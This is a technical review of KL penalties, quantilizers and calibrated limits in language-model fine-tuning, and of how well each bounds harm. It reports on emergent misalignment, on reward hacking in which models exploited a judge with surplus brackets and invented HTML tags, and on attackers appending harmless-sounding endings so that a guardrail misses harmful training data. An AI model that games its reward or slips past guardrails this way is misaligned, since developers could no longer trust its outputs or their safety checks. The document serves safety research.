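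On harmless data, the warm-up may have mattered more than the constraint. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum raised the share of harmful requests answered to 23.4 per cent. Adding only the warm-up reduced it to 3.8 per cent, and adding the constraint as well reduced it to 3.2 per cent. When the model was fine-tuned on the 100 harmful examples, the warm-up alone did not help. A provider worried mainly about careless customers could get much of the benefit from the warm-up, without choosing β.

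### Letting a safety score set the strength

A token's position is only a crude guide to its importance for safety, because an answer can start harmlessly and turn harmful halfway through. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base version, which has no safety training, give to each token on harmful questions. It then selects the 50 tokens with the largest differences as the ones to protect.

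*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a guardrail model, a classifier that providers already run to flag harmful text. Normally a guardrail judges each example as a whole, and the provider discards the examples that fail. The safety of the fine-tuned model then depends on how many harmful examples the guardrail misses. With a guardrail that missed 3 per cent, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the remaining examples scored 79.23 per cent for safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With one that missed 18 per cent, the score was 56.35 per cent. An attacker could lower the score further by adding a harmless-sounding ending to every harmful answer. The first guardrail then missed 34 per cent, and the score fell to 14.81 per cent.

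The method therefore has the guardrail judge the answer as it unfolds, one chunk at a time. Each chunk gets a score s, the guardrail's probability that the answer so far is safe, and the loss for each token in the chunk is

$$L_t=-\,s\,\ln\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})+(1-s)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t.$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the customer's answer, and the second keeps it close to the reference model. The KL term has 0.11λ times the weight of imitation when s is 0.9, and 19λ times the weight when s is 0.05. The harmless ending no longer hides the rest of the answer, because the score stays near zero until the ending begins, so the policy is held close to the reference for most of the answer.

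*Shape it Up!* reports an improvement of 20.41 per cent over the best earlier defence, with no loss of ability on the customer's task. It also proves an upper bound on how much more harmful the fine-tuned model can be than the original. The bound depends on the guardrail's errors and the chunk length.

This design adjusts the penalty at every chunk according to measured harm, which links the two more closely than any of the systems described so far. The overall strength λ still has to be tuned, and s is the guardrail's estimate of risk rather than a level of risk that anyone has agreed to accept. If the guardrail wrongly gives a harmful chunk a score of 1, the KL term vanishes there and the model learns the chunk.

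### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. This is a problem for providers because the training data may look unremarkable.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several defences that a provider could apply during a customer's fine-tuning. For the KL defence, they measured the divergence from the original model on the customer's own training examples and added λ times this divergence to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security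 advice.

They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also counted misaligned answers within the training domain, where they wanted the number to stay high because a provider might want to let customers teach a model a narrow and fairly harmless odd behaviour, and a defence that blocks all learning is of little use.

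The table averages the results for the 7-billion-parameter model over the four datasets, in per cent.

| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues chose a KL coefficient (λ) of 0.1 because it removed more than 90 per cent of the general misalignment and still left some of the narrow kind. This is closer to a stated tolerance than any other reason given so far, but it is relative, so a 90 per cent cut leaves more misalignment in a model that started with more. For example, with the same λ, the 32-billion-parameter model's misaligned answers fell by about the same proportion, from 30.3 to 2.8 per cent on average, but 5.8 per cent of its answers were still misaligned after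 training on legal advice.

An absolute standard would have led to a different choice of λ. Before any fine-tuning, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 0.08 per cent of the time. Keeping the rate at or below that level after fine-tuning on each of the four datasets would have required λ = 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the rate was at least 19 times that level on three of them.

The results come from single runs, and noise can change whether a setting reaches a 90 per cent reduction. For legal advice at λ = 0.1, the sweep gives 2.96 per cent, an 88 per cent reduction, while the main comparison gives 2.21 per cent, a 91 per cent reduction, with the same setting.

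### What the penalty cost

The same team tested whether the KL penalty stopped models from learning harmless tasks. They invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to solve 30 to 38 per cent of these problems. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the model solved at most 1 per cent, the same as with no training. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, accuracy was higher with the penalty than without it.

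The penalty discourages outputs that are very unlikely under the reference model, such as answers that treat a plus sign as multiplication. How often real customers need behaviour so far from the reference model's usual output is less clear. The penalized model did better than the ordinary one on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, scoring 44.6 per cent against 41.6.

In reinforcement learning, a larger KL coefficient (β) led to lower final accuracy. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent with no penalty. It reached 87.7 per cent with β = 0.1 and 78.3 per cent with β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3 per cent with β = 1.0.

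On the smaller model, other defences offered a better trade-off than the KL penalty. The team preferred mixing in ordinary safe examples, equal to 5 per cent of the customer's data, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the aligned model does. This cut general misalignment by 94.3 per cent on average and left learning of the narrow task intact. On the larger model, the KL penalty left less misalignment, an average of 2.8 per cent against 4.5 per cent with the added examples. Adding more examples helped there, so the comparison depends on how much extra data a provider is willing to use.

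The KL penalty also protects a model only during training runs that use it. Kaczér and colleagues cite research in which brief further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread again. A provider can enforce the penalty on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it without the penalty.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the training signal rewards the bad behaviour, so filtering the data doesn't help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which doesn't use an earlier model as a reference. This method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the reward. The length of the gradient measures how sharply the reward responds to small changes in the model's weights.

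The idea is that hacks tend to sit on narrow peaks in the reward. A judge may give a wrong answer top marks when its brackets are arranged in one peculiar way, but a lower score if the arrangement changes slightly. Penalizing steepness steers training toward broad plateaus, where the reward is more likely to be right. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this under assumptions that don't strictly hold for text, and warn that the reward could also be wrong on a plateau.

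They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, once with a language model judging the answers and once with a fixed rule that checked the result and its format. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
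| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Unregularized models trained with the judge learned to exploit it with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model collapsed without the KL penalty but reached a useful result with it. The fixed rule left much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points. This is consistent with the reasoning of teams that dropped the penalty for checkable rewards.

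Even the fixed rule allowed mild reward hacking. Without regularization, the smaller model concentrated on the easy points for correct formatting at the expense of correct answers. With gradient regularization, it scored slightly lower on formatting but solved more problems.

In the team's chat experiments, gradient regularization's win rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than the KL penalty's at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and 6.4 points higher at 3 billion. Its advantage was largest when the reward model was inaccurate. With the most accurate of three reward models, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference did slightly better.

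When developers choose the penalty strength that gives the best trusted score, as in these chat experiments, hacking affects the choice because it lowers that score. But a developer with no interest in safety would choose the same value, and a hack that didn't change the score wouldn't affect the choice.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why such remedies can't be guaranteed to reduce hacking without also losing some correct answers. Suppose a coding problem has two kinds of solution that pass the available tests, and one of them is a hack. The training record of prompts, responses and test results would be the same if the other one were the hack. A rule that uses only this record must treat the two cases alike, so if it suppresses the hack in one case, it suppresses the correct solution in the other. The argument applies to KL penalties, which use only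 the policy, the reference and the reward, and to gradient regularization, which uses even less.

The argument rules out a guarantee. Ackermann's results are compatible with it because the remedies happened to discourage the kind of hacks that occurred in those experiments. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to check whether they are really correct, and using the results to correct the direction of training. Tuning a coefficient against known answers also uses information about correctness, but only enough to set one number.

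### A penalty measured under the wrong prompt

Training a model to reason can itself weaken its refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. At every size, the model gave unsafe final answers to a larger share of harmful requests with thinking on. The share rose from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the increase for the largest model was small enough to be chance.

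One attempt to restore the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04 toward the starting model, the value *DeepSeekMath* had used. The other attempts used evolution strategies, which added random noise to the weights of 30 copies of the model, scored each copy, and moved the weights toward the copies that did well. One of these runs also had an anchor, which pulled the weights 0.5 per cent of the way back to their starting values at every update. Unlike a KL penalty, which limits drift in the model's output, the anchor limits drift in its weights.

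| Model | Unsafe responses (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B before safety training | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2 | 88.0 |
| Evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| Evolution strategies with anchor | 9.9 | 92.5 |

The anchored run brought the model's rate of unsafe responses to about 10.5 per cent, the rate for Qwen2.5-3B, from which VibeThinker was developed. The comparison with GRPO is weak evidence against KL penalties, because GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and the other methods on 30, with different numbers of responses. Each method was run only once. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the training reward and judged the final test, so some of the gain may reflect how that model grades responses.

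The anchor comparison is cleaner because the two evolution runs otherwise had the same settings. It is not obvious why a pull toward an unsafe starting model should make the result safer. Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor damps the random movement caused by noisy scores, and that it may preserve internal features connected with refusal. They did not test the second idea. They compared an anchor strength of 10 only with no anchor, which shows that an anchor helped but does not justify choosing 10 over other strengths. They did use safety to choose the stopping point, taking the checkpoint with the highest safety reward on 40 harmful validation prompts.

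All three runs trained with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model to refuse harmful requests. The team removed the prompt for the final test because people who download an open model may not include it. GRPO had the highest average reward during training, when the prompt was present, but the smallest improvement when it was removed.

A small KL divergence limits how far the rate of unsafe replies can move, by the same sort of inequality that Wahi used for errors in the proxy reward, but only on the prompts where the divergence was small. GRPO's penalty compared the two models with the safety instruction in the prompt, where both might refuse in nearly the same words. They could still differ a great deal in plain chat, and the recorded divergence would not show how much. A developer who wants the limit to cover plain chat has to measure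 the divergence there too.

The defences for customer fine-tuning have a similar gap. Kaczér and colleagues measured divergence on the customer's training examples, which covered code, law, medicine and security, and hoped the penalty would also protect answers to everything else. It largely did on their 24 questions, but the coefficient of 0.1 sets no bound on how far answers to other questions can change.

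## Budgets computed from a tolerated level of harm

The teams that counted harmful replies tried several penalty strengths and chose one based on the results. A developer could instead start from the rate of harm they will accept and compute how far fine-tuning may move the model. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposed a design called a quantilizer that allows this calculation.

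### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a trusted distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. For a language model, the trusted distribution could be the reference model, with the proxy reward ranking its responses. Each response in the top fraction then has probability π_ref(y)/q, and all others have zero. If the cutoff falls within a single response's probability, the quantilizer keeps only part of that probability. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model.

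The bound on harm follows in one line. Let C(y) be the cost of the harm done by response y, which is zero or more, and let Q be the quantilizer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]=\sum_y Q(y)\,C(y)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,C(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[C]}{q}.$$

If a model samples from the top fraction q of a reference model's responses, ranked by a proxy reward, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's. This bound holds even if the proxy reward ranks every harmful response at the very top, so the developer needs to know only how much harm the reference does on average, not which responses are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the smallest acceptable fraction as q = c/r, where c is that average and r is the average harm the developer will tolerate. For example, if the reference gives a harmful response once in 100,000 times and the developer will accept one in 1,000,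 then q is 0.01, and the model may sample from the top 1 per cent of the reference's responses.

A quantilizer also has the highest expected proxy reward possible under a given cap on probability ratios, as *When to use quantilization* explains. Moving probability from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones raises a policy's expected proxy reward, and doing so until the high-scoring responses reach the cap produces a quantilizer.

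The proof fails if benefits can offset harms. Suppose half of the reference's responses have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns only harmful responses. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that when the hidden part of the reward is unbounded in both directions, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee. A developer therefore has to measure harm separately from helpfulness.

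Carey also trained quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In Video Pinball, for example, a program can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than programs that optimized the score directly, which exploited the flaws in all three tasks. But in two of the tasks, including Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, and even there not strictly, because the networks learned from the top-scoring games and only approximated a true quantilizer. It would not strictly cover a language model fine-tuned on its own best responses either.

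Sampling directly from the top 1 per cent avoids that problem but takes about 100 attempts per answer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this adds only a few bits of optimization for a large amount of compute, and that developers would probably get more from training a bigger model for longer. One reply in the discussion is that quantilizers are meant for tasks where the trusted distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough.

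### What a KL budget permits

The quantilizer in the example has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and its harm rate is guaranteed to be at most one in 1,000. Another policy with the same divergence from the same reference could do harm 46 per cent of the time, because a KL budget limits only the average log probability ratio, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

To find how much harm a KL budget allows, divide the responses into harmful and harmless ones. Let p be the total probability of the harmful ones under the reference and h their probability under the policy. The harmful responses contribute h ln(h/p) to the divergence, plus h times the divergence between the two models' distributions within the harmful group. The harmless responses contribute the matching terms. Divergences within a group are never negative, so leaving them out gives

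$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\;\ge\;h\ln\frac hp+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-p}.$$

A policy that keeps the reference's proportions within each group reaches equality, so no better bound is possible from p and the divergence alone.

If harm is certain, h is 1 and the right-hand side is ln(1/p), the limit applied earlier to OpenAI's 2019 targets. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows certain harm if p is above e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. If the reference model does harm only once in a million responses, 10 nats still allows a harm rate of 76 per cent.

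With that safer reference, a much smaller budget of 0.1 nats permits a harmful-response rate of about 1.2 per cent, 12,000 times the original rate. The log-ratio on the harmful responses is then about 9.4 nats, but they make up only 1.2 per cent of the output, so they add 0.11 nats to the average. The remaining responses become slightly less likely, which brings the total down to 0.1.

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler bound,

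$$|h-p|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2},$$

which at 0.1 nats guarantees only that harm stays below about 22 per cent. Pinsker's inequality doesn't use p, so it has to hold for common events as well as rare ones. For an event with a reference probability of one half, it is nearly exact, allowing 72.4 per cent where the true maximum is 72.0. For rare harms it is far too loose.

Suppose the developer caps the log-ratio of every response at 0.1, instead of capping the average. No response can then become more than e^0.1, or 1.105, times as likely, so a harm rate of one in a million stays below about 1.1 in a million. Best-of-n sampling similarly makes no response more than n times as likely. A chi-squared penalty averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, and limits harm more tightly than a cap on the average log-ratio but less tightly than a cap on every response.

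The table shows the largest limits that would keep harm at or below one response in 1,000.

| Harm rate of the reference | Largest cap on the ratio | Divergence possible under that cap (nats) | Largest KL budget (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.013 |

For the same guarantee, a ratio cap leaves the policy far more room to learn than a KL budget does. A developer also gains more from a safer reference under a ratio cap. When the reference becomes 100,000 times safer, the permitted ratio grows by the same factor, but the KL budget grows only about ninefold. OpenAI's 2019 KL target of 6 nats is about 1,000 times the budget in the middle row.

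The same calculation works for the original Llama 2 chat model, which complied with 1.5 per cent of harmful test requests in the fine-tuning experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues. A provider willing to accept 5 per cent compliance could allow a ratio of up to 3.3, or a KL budget of 0.026 nats. Either limit would have to apply to the model's responses to harmful requests, and a customer's training data may not contain such requests.

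### What a KL coefficient guarantees

Most developers set a coefficient rather than a budget, so they need to know how much divergence the coefficient allows. Moya and colleagues worked this out in their September 2026 analysis of verifier errors. In their setting, a response earns 1 if the automatic check accepts it and 0 otherwise, and some accepted responses are wrong. Training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate minus β times the KL divergence.

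Under those conditions the objective never falls, so the penalty can never exceed the gain in acceptance. If the reference passes the check with probability a, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\le\frac{1-a}{\beta}.$$

Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of accepted errors, but only if the divergence is below 2 nats. If a is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 6 nats, so the inequality gives no protection. The coefficient would have to exceed 0.3 for the inequality to give any limit, and it would have to be 3,000 to guarantee a change of at most one percentage point.

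The two-outcome inequality helps if the reference rarely makes accepted errors. With a reference rate of one in a million and a tolerance of one in 1,000, the budget of 0.0059 nats corresponds to a β of about 100. But at that coefficient, the optimal policy raises the odds of an accepted answer by only 1 per cent, so training would achieve little.

A developer could justify a much smaller coefficient by assuming that training reaches its optimum. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. Keeping that ratio below 1,000 requires a β of at least 0.145, while a β of 0.001 allows a ratio of up to e^1000. This method computes β from a tolerated level of harm without assuming which responses the reward overrates. However, real training stops short of the optimum, and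 a partly trained policy is not guaranteed to stay under the same cap on every response.

Even a valid bound limits only the size of the change in accepted errors, not its direction, so the penalty can't guarantee fewer of them. It guarantees a low harm rate only if the reference's own harm rate and the divergence are both small. Pulling the policy toward the reference can also increase errors once the policy has improved. Moya and colleagues show this for a related penalty on the probability ratio between two accepted responses, one correct and one wrong. If training has made the policy favour the correct response more than the reference does, restoring the old ratio makes the wrong one more likely again.

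To test the audits they propose as a remedy, Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to replace a sequence of digits, using a check that tested only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After GRPO training, 99.4 per cent of test responses passed the check but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct each update, 95.2 per cent of test responses were correct. Their proof that the correction works assumes the audits cover every accepted error the policy makes, though partial coverage was enough in this experiment.

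### Calibrating the limit on data

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that developers usually tune a divergence budget or penalty weight, although they want to keep risk below some level. With the paper's method, the developer specifies that level, α, and the method uses records of how a safe policy behaved to compute the permitted deviation.

The method takes a safe policy and an optimized one and mixes them by clipping:

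$$\pi_b(y|x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(y|x),\;b\,\pi_{\rm safe}(y|x)\big).$$

A very small b gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The probabilities are rescaled to sum to one after clipping, which can make an action more than b times as likely as it is under the safe policy. Suppose there are two actions, and the safe policy takes the risky one with probability 0.1 while the optimized policy takes it with probability 0.8. With b = 2, the risky action's weight is clipped to 0.2 and the other action's weight is also 0.2. Rescaling gives each a probability of 0.5, which makes the risky action five times as likely as it is under the safe policy.

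To choose b, the developer collects actions from the safe policy and records which ones broke the safety constraint. For each candidate b, the method weights each record by how likely the new policy is to take that action relative to the safe policy. It also adds a hypothetical record with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight, to account for the next case. The method raises b from its smallest value until the weighted loss exceeds α, then keeps the last value that passed. Prinster and colleagues search upward because simply choosing the largest b that looks safe would favour values whose risk the data happened to understate.

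The developer can then sample from the mixed policy by drawing responses from one of the two originals and rejecting some of them. This takes extra computation at each use, but changing α requires no retraining.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε measures how much the chosen b changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. The guarantee assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that the prompts keep coming from the same distribution, and that every policy can produce the same set of actions. It is an average over prompts and calibration data, so the risk on a particular prompt can be higher. It also assumes exact weights, which would take too long to compute, so the published version approximates them.

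The extra term matters most for rare harms. Suppose replacing one record changes b by 1 percentage point on average. A tolerance of 5 per cent then weakens to a guarantee of about 6 per cent, while a tolerance of 0.1 per cent weakens to 1.1 per cent, eleven times the developer's tolerance.

The imaginary record also means that calibrating for rare harms takes many real records. Even if all n real records are harmless, the largest weight w must satisfy w/(n + w) ≤ α, taking the average weight as 1. For a tolerance α of one in 1,000, a largest weight of 10 takes about 10,000 records, and a weight of 1,000 takes about a million.

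### What the tests covered

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a statistical model chose which examples to learn from in three tabular datasets, and some examples were off limits. The method held violations at the chosen 20 per cent while prediction error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without the limit on violations.

The second task is closer to language-model fine-tuning. The team trained a 14-million-parameter transformer to improve sequences in artificial problems that imitate biological design, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. Without control, more than 80 per cent of the model's proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept that share near the chosen level, and tolerances above 60 per cent gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Tolerances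 that high are reasonable for failed designs but not for dangerous replies, and the team didn't test the method at rates such as one in 1,000.

A third experiment, the closest of these tests to a deployed assistant, used a related calibration method to decide which claims to keep in stored medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. It did not limit the model's deviation from a safe policy. The share of false claims stayed at or below the target at every level tested. An alternative called Learn Then Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the risk is below the target with high probability rather than on average, but it discarded more true claims.

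Other methods set a limit on harm but not on divergence. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that samples responses until one has a harm score below a calibrated threshold. If half of the responses to a prompt pass, this takes two attempts on average and makes each passing response twice as likely. A developer can therefore calculate the ratio cap for this kind of filter.

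*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes limits on average cost because many mild harms and a few catastrophic ones can produce the same average. The paper instead constrains the whole distribution of costs during training. It requires the chance of exceeding any given cost to be no higher than under a comparison distribution, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. A developer worried about rare disasters would have good reason to prefer this to a limit on the average, though it still depends on a cost score that assigns high costs to those disasters.

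### Trusting the reference

The ratio and KL calculations all depend on the reference's harm rate, which is hard to measure when it is low. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the reference does harm less than once in a million responses, a developer would have to check about 3 million responses and find no harm. Finding none in 3,000 responses would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, and a developer who tolerates no more than that rate would then have a divergence budget of zero.

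The rate of harm also depends on what the user is trying to do. A model that does harm once in a million ordinary conversations may do so once in ten when a user is trying to provoke it. A ratio cap of 100 would limit harm to one in 10,000 ordinary conversations but would allow it in every conversation where the user is trying to provoke it.

Agents raise a further problem because the ratios multiply across actions. If an agent takes 20 actions and each can become twice as likely, a harmful sequence of 20 can become about a million times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but only for a finite set of situations. For a language-model agent, the developer would have to cap the ratio for the whole sequence of actions, which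 would allow only a very small increase in probability at each step.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or choose an acceptable risk. It also warns that raising the risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The formula computes a limit from whatever tolerance the developer chooses, so a developer can still raise the tolerance to get a better score.

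## Arguments over whether a KL limit can guarantee safety

The bounds on harm in the previous section require a measured harm rate for the reference model. Some researchers have hoped, more simply, that a policy kept close to a reasonably safe model will also be reasonably safe, even in situations nobody has tested. The main argument for this treats fine-tuning as a Bayesian update. Critics have found problems with the reward, the reference model, and measuring divergence over actions rather than their results.

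### Fine-tuning as conditioning

A pretrained language model predicts text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a predictor is easier to reason about than a system that pursues goals, so it would help if the model remained a predictor after RL. Under what the paper calls the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the fine-tuned model still predicts text, but only text that meets a condition set by the reward. For example, if the reward is 1 for an image with a cat in it and 0 otherwise, maximizing the reward amounts to predicting images given that they show a cat.

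Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-penalized optimum as a Bayesian update in which β sets the strength of the evidence. A large β makes the update modest, while removing the penalty makes it infinite, as if the reward were absolute truth.

In one case the update is exactly Bayes' rule. Suppose p(y) is a rater's estimate of the probability that response y has some property, such as being honest, and the reward is ln p(y). The optimal policy is then

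$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1, this is the reference model conditioned on the property. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, as if ten independent raters had all confirmed the property. A response with p = 0.9 is then upweighted 357 times as much as one with p = 0.5, compared with 1.8 times at β = 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends rewards of this kind, or at least bounded rewards, which also limit the size of the update.

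The Bayesian reading therefore implies β = 1 for log-probability rewards but no particular value for ordinary reward-model scores. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers "limited guidance" on choosing such settings.

Shenfeld and colleagues provide some empirical support for keeping a fine-tuned model close to the original. They found that how much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. If careful behaviour is something a model can forget, a small divergence should help preserve it.

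But the same reward can fit several conditions. A model rewarded for helpfulness might end up predicting a very helpful AI, or an AI that is pretending to be helpful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises this problem but offers no general solution. The KL penalty favours whichever of the two was already more likely under the reference model, which may not be the safe one.

Fine-tuned models also don't behave quite as the theory predicts. A Bayesian update would keep equally rewarded responses in their old proportions, but RL often makes a model produce one of them most of the time and the others rarely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes this as a sign that real models may differ from the ideal update in other, more worrying ways.

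### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true value plus an error, and shows that the outcome of optimizing it under a KL limit depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Personal wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, but human height is not.

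They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and make responses with rewards above t more common, so that their total probability is c/t for some constant c. Leave everything else in its old proportions. The average reward then rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now earn more than t. The divergence is roughly

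$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

The table works this out for a reference model whose reward exceeds any t above 1 with probability 1/t³, using c = 10.

| Threshold t | Frequency above t, reference | Frequency above t, policy | Gain in average reward | Divergence (nats) |
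|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

If the policy's frequency falls a little more slowly, as 1/t^0.8, the gain grows without limit and the divergence still goes to zero.

In the third row, 99.9 per cent of the responses are the reference model's usual ones. If true value is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the divergence shrinks, so the huge proxy reward comes with no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

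The same mathematics applies to harm. A KL budget limits how often the policy does harm, and the limit depends on the reference model's harm rate. But if harm severity is heavy-tailed, no budget above zero limits the average harm.

A larger β doesn't solve the problem. Even at β = 100, the KL penalty is only 2.0 for the policy in the third row, which gains 15, and 0.03 for the one in the fourth row. The sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every β, so no optimal policy exists. The objection therefore applies to KL itself. A cap on probability ratios, like a quantilizer's, would rule these policies out, since the one in the third row makes some responses a billion times as likely.

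### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The weakest penalty is then best, so this theory doesn't give an intermediate coefficient either.

Gao and colleagues' gold reward rose and then fell, which fits neither errors that are independent of true value nor a limitless gain. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because real errors depend on true value. Even when errors average zero at every level of true value, they can be large for ordinary answers and absent for exceptional ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary answers whose errors happen to raise their scores.

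One study looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B and a model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also used a search method developed for finding jailbreaks. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama 2's own text, and its log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote this sequence 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by about 13 nats and raise average reward by about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart would require a far larger gain in reward per nat of divergence.

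The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. The result is still evidence against the problem in chat models trained with these reward models. Training might also fail to find such policies even where they exist. A run that samples a few million responses would almost never produce a one-in-a-trillion response, although it could reach one gradually through similar, more common responses.

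Bounding the reward removes the problem as stated. The pass-or-fail checks used for reasoning models are already bounded. GRPO's rescaling has a similar effect, because the largest possible advantage in a group of eight is √7, or about 2.6, however high the best response scores. But bounding the reward can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its profits and losses were clipped, its reward would not reflect the full size of the largest ones. A bounded reward can also rate bad responses above good ones.

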